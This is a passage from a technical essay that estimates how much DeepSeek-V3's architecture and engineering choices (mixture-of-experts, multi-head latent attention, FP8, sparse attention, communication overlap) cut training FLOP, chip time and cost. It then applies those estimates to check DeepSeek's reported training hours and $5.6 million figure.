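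DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoids this trade-off by balancing the load with a bias, b_i, for each expert instead of a penalty that interferes with what the model learns. The router ranks experts by s_i + b_i, but the layer weights their outputs by s_i alone. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one. For example, if an overloaded expert has a score of 0.30 and a bias of −0.05, and an underloaded one has a score of 0.27 and a bias of 0, the second expert gets the token because 0.27 is more than 0.25. Its output's weight is still its score, 0.27.

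DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", which is slightly misleading because the method still includes a very small balancing penalty. In *Slicing and Dicing*, most balancing settings gave nearly the same quality, although a strong bias adjustment could hurt models with 512 or more experts. Better balancing therefore probably saves DeepSeek more chip time than FLOP.

### Counting the operations

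Section one's rule for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, needs one change for MoE models. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10^25 for the same text, or 18 times as much.

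The rule gives a slight underestimate because some of the work in attention doesn't involve parameters. Dai and colleagues' operation counts for their 16-billion-parameter model work out to about 6.5 per active parameter per token. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* that the error can be much larger. Across the more than 670 MoE models they trained, designs ranged from 7 to 17 operations per active parameter. Those were small models processing 8,192-token passages, which is the worst case. The uncounted work grows in proportion to a model's width, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the error should be much smaller for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

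### Why an 18-fold cut is worth about twofold

The 18-fold saving is relative to a dense model of the same size, whereas the compute-equivalent gain is relative to a dense model of the same quality, which can be much smaller. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than DeepSeek-V3, so a lab wouldn't need one that large to match it. If the gain is 2, for example, a dense model with about 74 billion parameters trained on the same text could match DeepSeek-V3.

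In the larger experiments in *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai and colleagues trained an MoE model with 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.9 billion parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens. The two performed about equally overall, and the MoE model used 40.5% as many operations. That is a reduction of about 2.5 times, although the model had almost six times as many total parameters as active ones. The MoE model did better on a set of trivia questions (64.8 against 59.7) but worse on MMLU, the general knowledge test (45.0 against 48.2). Dai and colleagues attribute its weakness on multiple-choice tests to its smaller attention component, which had 0.5 billion parameters against 2.5 billion in the dense model.

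In an early test at a larger scale, an MoE model with 145 billion parameters matched DeepSeek's dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the operations, a gain of 3.5. A variant that activated half as many experts did nearly as well with 18.2%, a gain of 5.5. But DeepSeek trained these models on only 245 billion tokens, which for the dense model is fewer than four per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 recommended under the Chinchilla rule. By the Chinchilla formula, a dense model with 22 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with about 1.7 times less compute. Against that baseline, the gain of 3.5 falls to about 2. The MoE models were also trained on too little text, so this correction may be somewhat too large.

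Other estimates are about 2 or lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used a factor of 2 for MoE, which is an upper limit from a review of the literature. One paper on image models found slightly less than 2, and another comparison at equal FLOP found much less. OLMoE, an open MoE model that Niklas Muennighoff and others released in 2024, showed larger gains, but its developers didn't compare it with dense models at equal FLOP, so those gains can't be treated as compute-equivalent.

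Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison, in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, and tuned the dense baselines as well as the MoE designs. At 2 billion parameters, the best MoE model activated 20% of its parameters and beat a dense model of the same total size and training compute. Its score was a little over halfway between that model's score and the score of a dense model with 1.8 times the compute, which implies a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.4 times.

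At 7 billion parameters, the MoE model beat a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute on 12 of the 16 tests that the paper lists for the pre-trained models. This suggests a gain of about 2 times in compute efficiency, but both models were weak. They scored 32.9% and 31.3% on MMLU, where guessing would get 25%.

MoE models also need more text. With the same compute, the best 2-billion-parameter MoE model processed 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense one. Li and colleagues found that training on the same text about twice was nearly as good as using new text, but that further repetition hurt. A lab with little compute but plenty of good training data can therefore benefit more from MoE than one short of data.

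DeepSeek-V3 activates only 5.5% of its parameters, far less than the 20% that worked best in these experiments. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek chose badly, because Li and colleagues held the total number of parameters fixed, which makes sense for a developer that is short of memory. If a lab instead fixes the number of active parameters, and so the compute per token, it can add inactive parameters that require almost no extra operations. In *Slicing and Dicing*, performance under that condition kept improving up to the highest ratio tested, 128 expert parameters for every active one.

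Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, give by far the highest estimate. They put the gain at 20 for an MoE run of 10^20 FLOP and at over 40 beyond 10^25. They fitted these formulas to more than 100 training runs, where N is total parameters, D is training tokens and G is the number of pieces into which they split each full-size expert:

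MoE loss = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

Dense loss = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

They predict a loss of 2.49 for an MoE run of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. By the second formula, a dense model needs about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP to reach that loss. That is 19 times as much, which agrees with their claim.

The figure of 40 is an extreme extrapolation. The largest MoE models in the experiments activated about 58 million parameters and trained on at most 130 billion tokens, so no run took more than about 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP is more than 200,000 times larger. The loss floor of 0.47 is also suspiciously low, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists fits with floors between 1.68 and 2.01. At 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues predict an MoE loss of 1.50, which is below all of those floors. The floor depends on the text and the tokeniser,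 but a gap this wide suggests that the formulas fail for large runs.

They may still be right that the gain grows with scale. An earlier study by Aidan Clark and others had predicted that dense models would overtake MoE models at around a trillion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this prediction to the study training every model on 130 billion tokens, far too few for models of that size. In *Slicing and Dicing*, MoE models with 10 and 20 million active parameters did worse than dense ones until the team trained them on 5 to 20 times as much text, while those with 50 million or more usually did better. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which fine-grained MoE models with more than 50 billion parameters matched or beat dense ones at similar or lower compute. None of these results shows how large the gain is for a run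 of 10^24 FLOP, and the largest of the 2026 scaling experiments by Wan and colleagues used 3 × 10^20.

| Comparison | Gain over dense models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, literature review | at most 2 | Mixed sources, some on image models |
| Li and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | about 1.4 | Small models of equal total size |
| Li and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | about 2 | Models close to guessing on some tests |
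| Dai and colleagues, 16 billion parameters | 2.5 | Mixed benchmark results |
| Dai and colleagues, 145 billion parameters | 3.5, or about 2 after correction | Too little training text |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 to over 40 | Extrapolation from tiny models |

For a lab that uses MoE, the best single estimate of the gain over a dense model is 2, and 3.5 is a generous upper limit. The gain over another MoE model is between 1 and about 1.35, depending on how old that model's design is. These gains overlap with those from other techniques.

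### What the savings cost

MoE saves operations but not memory. All 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters have to be stored on chips during training, even though each token uses only 37 billion. At two bytes each, they take up 1.3 terabytes, which requires 17 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 37 billion used for one token would fit on a single chip. DeepSeek's optimiser, AdamW, also stores two running averages for every parameter.

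A developer can vary a model's parameter count while keeping the number of operations per token nearly the same. Wan and colleagues compared three such designs, which had between 5.3 and 10.0 billion parameters. They found that in larger training runs, a wider range of designs works with little loss of quality, so a lab can choose one that suits its hardware.

Mixture-of-experts models also require a lot of communication between chips. The experts are spread over many chips, so in nearly every layer each token's data has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers per layer, but it reports that communication still took about as long as computation. Its engineers had to make the two happen at the same time so that chips weren't idle while they waited for data.

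The best reason to have shared experts may be that they sit on the same chip as the token, so the chip can run them while data for the other experts is in transit. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-V2 did this. Shared experts could therefore save time even if they don't make the model better.

However, very small experts give the router more scores to calculate, and chips handle many small matrix multiplications less efficiently than a few large ones. In one test by Krajewski and colleagues, a model with each expert split into 8 pieces trained faster than one with each expert split into 16, because the extra routing work cancelled out the benefit of the finer split. For similar reasons, Dai and colleagues went no smaller than a quarter of the normal expert size in their 16-billion-parameter model.

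MoE therefore reduces chip time by less than it reduces FLOP. Li and colleagues included dense models with about twice the compute partly because MoE models usually use chips less efficiently. If an MoE model used its chips half as efficiently as a dense one, halving the operations would save no GPU-hours. So DeepSeek's savings in chip time depended on its engineering as well as on the model's design.

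## Multi-head latent attention and FP8: savings in memory and chip time

Mixture-of-experts cuts the number of operations in a training run. DeepSeek-V3's two other well-known techniques, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and the FP8 number format, hardly change that number. They save memory, chip time and money, so they do much more to explain a low training cost than a low FLOP total.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large dense model. Nearly all of this tenfold difference comes from the number of active parameters, which is 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3 and 405 billion in Llama. MLA and FP8 contribute almost nothing to it.

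### What a model stores while it writes

The attention part of each layer consists of many heads working in parallel, and each head does the following for every token:

1. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter lists called the query, the key and the value.
2. It multiplies the query with the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is a score, and a high score means that the earlier token is relevant.
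3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, a step called softmax.
4. It multiplies each earlier token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

As a formula, with the sum running over the token t itself and every earlier token j, and with d as the length of a key:

output = Σ softmax(q_t · k_j / √d) × v_j

During training, the whole passage is available from the start, so the chips calculate all the keys and values at once. When the model writes new text, however, it produces one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These never change, so the chips store them in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chips have to read all of it to produce the next one. Zhao and colleagues explain that chips can do this arithmetic much faster than their memory can deliver the numbers, so memory speed limits how fast a model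 writes.

With ordinary attention, each token adds this much to the cache:

memory per token = layers × heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

The simplest way to shrink the cache of keys and values is to let several heads share one key and one value. In multi-query attention all heads share a single pair, which speeds up text generation but lowers quality and sometimes makes training unstable, according to *Grouped Value Attention* (2026). Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads has its own pair. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 8 groups each, and every key and value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, it stores 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or about 516 kilobytes, for every token, where one 2 counts the key and the value and the other counts the bytes.

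### Compressing the keys and values

Instead of sharing keys and values between heads, MLA, which DeepSeek first used in its DeepSeek-V2 model, stores a compressed summary from which every head can rebuild its own. In DeepSeek-V3, where each token's list has 7,168 numbers, it works like this:

1. A learned matrix compresses the token's 7,168 numbers into a summary of 512.
2. Two more matrices expand the summary into a separate key and value for each of the 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each.
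3. A fourth matrix produces a short extra key of 64 numbers, which carries the token's position in the text. All the heads share it, and each head attaches it to its own key.

The chips store only the summary and the extra key.

Rebuilding the keys of every earlier token each time the model writes a new one would be slow, but the model can avoid it. If c is the summary and W the matrix that expands it into a key, the score is

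q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

The chips can therefore apply W to the new token's query once and compare the result directly with the stored summaries. Before deploying the model, engineers can even merge W into the matrix that produces the query.

This shortcut is why MLA needs a separate position key. DeepSeek's models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that if this rotation came between the matrices being merged, the merged matrix would depend on the distance between the two tokens, so no single matrix would work for every pair. MLA therefore leaves position out of the compressed part and handles it with the 64 extra numbers.

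DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so it stores 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes, per token. The table compares this with other designs, all at two bytes per number. The first and fourth rows are hypothetical versions of DeepSeek-V3. In the first, the keys of all the heads together have 7,168 numbers, as do the values, which is usual for a model of this width.

| Design | Memory per token | Memory for 128,000 tokens |
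|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary attention | 1,749 KB | 224 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 with 8 shared pairs | 250 KB | 32 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 with MLA | 70 KB | 9 GB |

MLA needs about 25 times less memory than ordinary attention. Its advantage over Llama is sevenfold, partly because Llama has about twice as many layers. Against a model of the same depth with eight shared key-value pairs, the advantage is 3.6-fold.

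### Why training still takes as many operations

Pre-training doesn't use a KV cache, so MLA saves no cache memory there. By a rough count from the sizes DeepSeek published, MLA has about 187 million parameters in each layer, compared with about 206 million for ordinary attention of the usual size, which saves about 1 billion active parameters in the whole model. But DeepSeek-V3 has more heads than usual for its width, so comparing queries with keys and adding up the values takes more arithmetic. In passages of 4,096 tokens, the length DeepSeek used for pre-training, this takes roughly 31 billion operations per token, compared with 11 billion for ordinary attention.

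Adding six operations per active parameter gives about 253 billion operations per token with MLA and 240 billion without it. The figure with MLA is close to the 250 billion that DeepSeek's engineers report. By this count, MLA increases training FLOP by about 5%. At 250 billion operations per token, pre-training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the 3.3 × 10^24 given by the rule of six operations per active parameter.

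MLA saves some memory during training. It compresses the queries as well as the keys and values, which shrinks the intermediate results that the chips have to store until the backward pass. DeepSeek also discards the expanded keys and values and recomputes them when needed, which saves more memory but adds a few operations.

### Whether compression hurts the model

If MLA made a model better at the same training compute, it would also have a compute-equivalent gain. The main evidence is DeepSeek's own comparison in its DeepSeek-V2 report, and some later accounts make stronger claims about it than others. Ji and colleagues write that MLA performed better than ordinary attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) agrees and adds that designs with shared keys perform worse than ordinary attention. The Huxiu article credits MLA with cutting memory by more than 93%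 and improving quality. DeepSeek's V3 report makes a weaker claim, calling the performance "comparable" to that of ordinary attention. None of these sources converts the difference into compute, so the safest assumption is a gain of about 1.

Ji and colleagues, from Fudan University and other Chinese institutions outside DeepSeek, tested compression differently, by converting finished models to MLA and retraining them briefly on 0.3% to 0.6% as much text as the original training used. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a 92% smaller cache lowered the score on LongBench, a test of long documents, by only 0.5%. Smaller models lost more. With an 87.5% smaller cache, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on average across six reasoning and knowledge tests, while a model with 360 million parameters lost 4.6. Converting a finished model is a harder test than training with MLA from the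 start, so these losses probably overstate how much MLA itself lowers scores.

*Virtual Head Attention* (2026) points out that MLA needs specially written chip code and a non-standard system for running the model. A lab with strong engineers can handle this, but a small team may prefer grouped-query attention.

### Cheaper writing makes reasoning training cheaper

In reasoning training, the model learns mostly from long answers it writes itself, so its writing speed matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues call this speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

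MLA helps here because the answers are long. Once an answer reaches 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 reads about 2.2 gigabytes of cached numbers to write the next token, compared with 56 gigabytes under ordinary attention. A smaller cache also lets each chip work on more answers at once. Suppose that writing answers takes three quarters of the chip time in reasoning training, and that a smaller cache makes it twice as fast. The whole stage then takes 62.5% as long, making it 1.6 times as fast, although the model performs about the same number of operations.

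The saving matters more as labs spend more on post-training. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the model's post-training budget at more than 10% of its pre-training cost.

### Sparse attention for long texts

MLA makes each stored token smaller, but the model still has to compare every new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons. At 4,096 tokens, these comparisons take about an eighth of the total operations. At 128,000 tokens, by the same count as before, they would take about 980 billion operations per token, more than four times as many as the rest of the model.

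After pre-training, DeepSeek trained V3 for 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on passages of 128,000, about 126 billion tokens in all. By the company's figures, this used roughly five times as many GPU-hours per token as pre-training, probably mainly because attention takes more computation per token on longer passages.

DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention to reduce computation. For each token, a small component called the indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the full attention calculation then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For a passage of length L, the compute for the main calculation grows in proportion to L × 2,048 instead of L². The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but it takes little compute because it has few heads and runs in FP8. In a passage of 128,000 tokens, the average token has about 64,000 tokens before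 it, so the main calculation uses about one in 31 of them.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and continued training it on 944 billion tokens. The two models performed about equally on standard tests, but the version with the indexer scored four points higher on an independent long-document benchmark.

The design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and compresses neighbouring tokens together. Most layers alternate between two methods:

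- Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, and then picks the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 of them in the larger model.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries.

Both methods also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as DeepSeek-V3.2 for each token it writes, and 10% as much cache memory. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations and 7% as much memory. DeepSeek measures these operations in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", which presumably means an operation in a longer format counts for more. Part of the memory saving comes from storing most of the cache in 8 bits instead of 16. These percentages are useful for estimating cost, but an analyst can't use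 them in a comparison of plain FLOP.

Sparse attention is a partial exception to the rule that attention savings don't reduce training compute, because it removes operations when passages are long. But most pre-training doesn't use long passages. With passages of 4,096 tokens, keeping 2,048 earlier tokens would avoid only a quarter of the comparisons, or about 3% of all operations, before counting those the indexer adds. DeepSeek trained V4 with dense attention until passages reached 64,000 tokens, then switched to sparse attention. Sparse attention also came too late to help DeepSeek-V3 or R1.

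### Training with 8-bit numbers

A computer stores a non-integer number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The usual format for training, BF16, has 16 bits, 7 of them for the mantissa. FP8 has 8 bits, and in the version that DeepSeek used, 1 holds the sign, 4 the exponent and 3 the mantissa. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent 128 values and FP8 only eight (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on). The largest number in this version of FP8 is 448, and the smallest above zero is about 0.002.

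Shorter numbers take up half the memory and take half the time to move, and the chips can multiply them up to twice as fast. The FLOP count doesn't change, because the chips do the same operations at lower precision. Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time before DeepSeek-V3, and researchers had published work on it since at least 2022. But DeepSeek's engineers say no large open model had used it, probably because rounding errors can ruin a long training run.

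DeepSeek limited the errors in three ways. First, it used FP8 only for the large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic. It kept higher precision for the steps that are sensitive to rounding or too cheap to be worth speeding up:

- the first and last parts of the model, which turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into predictions
- the routers that choose experts
- normalisation
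- the comparison of queries with keys

It also kept a master copy of the parameters in higher precision, because each training step changes a parameter by too little for FP8 to record. For example, the next FP8 value above 1.25 is 1.375, so adding a correction of 0.001 to 1.25 would leave it unchanged. The model learns through millions of these small corrections.

Second, it scaled numbers in small groups. FP8 covers a narrow range, so the training program first multiplies the numbers by a scaling factor that makes the largest one fit. With one factor for a whole matrix, a single extreme number can make the others too small to store accurately. If the largest number is 10,000, scaling it to FP8's maximum of 448 turns an ordinary value of 0.02 into about 0.0009, which FP8 rounds to zero. If the same value is in a group whose largest number is 5, the scaled value is about 1.79, which FP8 stores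 as 1.75, an error of just over 2%. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 numbers in a token's intermediate results and for every block of 128 × 128 parameters.

The size and shape of the groups matter. In one experiment, DeepSeek used one scaling factor for each 128 × 128 block of correction signals, so different tokens shared a factor. Training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The team suspects that some tokens have much larger signals than others, so a shared factor could not represent the small ones accurately.

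Third, DeepSeek added up the products more precisely. Multiplying matrices means adding thousands of products, and DeepSeek's H800 chips keep only about 14 bits of precision while they add FP8 products. This caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

DeepSeek then compared FP8 with BF16 by training two pairs of models, one with about 16 billion parameters each on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with about 230 billion each on 0.9 trillion. The loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16, which DeepSeek regards as within the normal randomness of training. By the Chinchilla formula, however, a loss 0.25% higher at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 is equivalent to training with about 15% less compute. That is the worst case, and there may be no penalty at all. If anything, FP8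 slightly increases the FLOP needed for a given capability.

If the test models had as many active parameters as the DeepSeek-V2 models they resembled, the four runs in this check took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the main pre-training run by the rule of six. A compute figure for the final run doesn't include them.

### What twice the peak speed gives in practice

DeepSeek says that FP8 "theoretically doubles" the speed of the matrix multiplications, but it doesn't report how much faster the whole training run became. The overall gain must be smaller, since FP8 doesn't speed up the steps that stay in 16 bits or shorten the time chips spend waiting.

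If a share f of the original training time goes to work that FP8 makes twice as fast, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/2)

If 50% of the computation runs at double speed, the overall speed-up is 1.33, and if 80% does, it is 1.67. The comparison of queries with keys stays in 16 bits and makes up about 12% of DeepSeek-V3's operations, so the speed-up would be about 1.8 even if everything else ran at double speed. Converting numbers between formats also takes time, and on the H800 the small-group scaling requires moving data often between different parts of the chip. A range of 1.3 to 1.8 therefore seems reasonable.

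Zhao and colleagues describe how converting data can cancel out the benefit of a shorter format. They designed another 8-bit format for sending data between chips that was more accurate than FP8 in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. But encoding and decoding could add 50% to 100% to the work of sending the data, so they left the format out of DeepSeek-V3.

The memory savings are more certain than the savings in chip time. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up over 1.34 terabytes in a 16-bit format, and FP8 cuts this roughly in half, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems. This halving applies to running the finished model. During training, the master copy of the parameters stays in higher precision, and most of the saving comes from the intermediate results.

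DeepSeek-V4 stores each parameter in most of its experts in 4 bits. At peak speed, current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. So for now, the 4-bit format saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations or the chip time they take at peak speed.

### Hiding communication and predicting two tokens

Mixture-of-experts models send a lot of data between chips, which was a particular problem for DeepSeek because its H800 chips had slower connections. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 that complies with American export rules. Its links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100.

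DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, overlaps communication with computation. While the chips calculate for one group of tokens, they send and receive data for another. Since communication and computation take about equally long, this would ideally halve the training time. But DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. Computation therefore takes about 18% longer, which limits the speedup to about 1.7 times. DeepSeek also sends data to the experts in FP8 and returns the results in 16 bits, which cuts the traffic by a quarter compared with 16 bits both ways.

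The FP8 speed-up depends on overlapping calculation with data transfer, because faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data. DeepSeek later refined the overlapping for V4 by splitting the experts into small waves, so that calculation can start before all the data arrives. In general use, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as on a good system without this feature. In demanding cases, such as writing answers for reinforcement learning, it ran up to 1.96 times as fast.

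Multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek adapted from published work by Fabian Gloeckle and others, trains the model to predict the next two tokens instead of one. A small extra module makes the second prediction. By DeepSeek's published sizes, this module adds roughly 4% to the operations in training. DeepSeek tested it on a small and a large model:

| Test | Small model without it | Small model with it | Large model without it | Large model with it |
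|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |

Each model improved on eight of the nine benchmarks in the full test, but neither predicted text noticeably better. The technique might therefore substitute for some training compute if capability is measured by benchmark scores, but for almost none if it is measured by loss. DeepSeek didn't estimate how much extra training would have produced the same gains in benchmark scores.

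The module can also speed up writing. The main model checks the module's guess for the second token and accepts it 85% to 90% of the time, so DeepSeek-V3 writes 1.8 times as many tokens per second for each answer. Zhao and colleagues note that the method slightly lowers the chips' total output, so although users wait less, it doesn't necessarily save GPU-hours.

### Which savings belong in which comparison

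A saving counts only if it lowers the quantity being compared. FLOP comparisons reflect techniques that let a model reach the same capability with fewer operations. GPU-hour comparisons also reflect techniques that help chips perform operations faster or wait less. Dollar comparisons reflect all of these, plus the price of chip time. The table shows which comparisons each technique's saving counts in, assuming that the comparison model lacks the technique.

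| Technique | FLOP | GPU-hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | About 2 times fewer | A smaller saving, depending on engineering | Same as GPU-hours |
| Multi-head latent attention | No saving, perhaps 5% more | Little in pre-training, more in reasoning training | Same, plus cheaper use |
| Sparse attention | A saving only on long passages | A saving only on long passages | Same, plus cheaper use |
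| FP8 | No saving | 1.3 to 1.8 times fewer | Same, plus cheaper use |
| Overlapping communication | No saving | Up to 1.7 times fewer | Same as GPU-hours |
| Multi-token prediction | About 4% more, perhaps offset by better scores | Little or no saving | Little or no saving |
| Cheaper chip rental | No saving | No saving | The full difference in price |

The two labs from the first section show what goes wrong when an analyst mixes units. Lab A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a year later Lab B matched it with 3 × 10^24. Suppose that Lab A's chips sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second in BF16 and cost $4 an hour. Lab B's sustain 6 × 10^14 because it uses FP8, and they cost $2 an hour. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the allowance is 3, and the results are:

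| Unit | Lab A | Lab B | Gap | Gap divided by the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 10 | 3.3 |
| GPU-hours | 20.8 million | 1.4 million | 15 | 5 |
| Dollars | $83 million | $2.8 million | 30 | 10 |

Only the first row is a valid test, because researchers measure the yearly rate in FLOP. An analyst who started from the dollar figures would try to explain a factor of 10, but two thirds of it (about half on a logarithmic scale) comes from the number format and the price of chips.

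 The number format accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the price for a factor of 2, which together turn 3.3 into 10.

The opposite mistake is to count savings in chip time as savings in FLOP, which makes a lab look more innocent than it should. Suppose Lab A trains a dense model with ten times as many FLOP as Lab B uses for a mixture-of-experts model. An analyst divides that gap by 2 for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for FP8 and 1.7 for overlapping communication, leaving a factor of about 2, which seems small enough to ignore. But FP8 and overlapping communication didn't reduce the number of operations Lab B used, so the analyst should divide only by 2, which leaves a factor of 5.

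Savings in chip time do matter when a lab is suspected of owning too few chips to have done the training it reports. A lab that runs 2,000 chips for 60 days has 2.9 million GPU-hours. In that time, its chips can perform about 4.1 × 10^24 operations at a BF16 speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, or about 6.2 × 10^24 at an FP8 speed of 6 × 10^14. An analyst who assumed BF16 speeds would conclude that a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP required hidden chips, but the lab could have done it with its own chips in FP8.

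## Working through DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to run the whole test on it. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule of six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 3.7 × 10^24 when all attention computation is included. Anyone can download the model and confirm the number of active parameters.

### The hours and the $5.6 million

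The run used 2,048 H800 chips. DeepSeek splits the chip time into three stages and calculates its cost by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Dividing the operations by the chip time is a way to check the reported hours. The chip time totals about 1.0 × 10^10 seconds, so each chip averaged roughly 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.4 × 10^14 if only the pre-training hours count. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the H800's peak speed in FP8 at 1.5 × 10^15, so the chips ran at about 23% of peak. This is within the 15% to 35% range that Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes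 for pre-training in general. A figure of 60% or 70% would have suggested that DeepSeek had left hours out.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3's published design and predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Both are within about 12% of the figures above.

Epoch AI thinks the real puzzle is why the run took so long. Each token's data has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers, which means moving about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. Sending that much over the links between servers would take the cluster more than 11 days. The results then have to come back, and both transfers happen again when the cluster computes corrections to the model. Without the measures DeepSeek took to shorten these transfers and overlap them with computation, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of pre-training.

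Outsiders can't check the token count, as Amodei points out. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text as it reported, the true compute would be double and any shortfall would halve. But a very large understatement is implausible, because a model with 37 billion active parameters would need to train on about 170 trillion tokens to use as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for its much larger V4-Pro model in 2026.

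### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek says its figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying chips. Some of V3's fine-tuning data came from an internal version of R1. The 5,000 post-training hours probably also exclude the chip time needed to train that model and generate its answers.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips over its history. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believe it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shares these with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two also use them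 for trading and serving users. These are outside estimates, not company accounts. Amodei's essay also gives the figure of 50,000 chips, but he took it from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't a second source.

If the estimate is right, the chips could supply about 440 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final run used 0.6% of that. Much of the rest went to research. According to Patel and colleagues, multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months to develop. Other labs also spend most of their research compute on experiments.

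The omissions make it wrong to compare $5.6 million with the billions that American labs spend in total, but they don't affect the test, which compares one final run with another.

### Against Llama 3.1 405B

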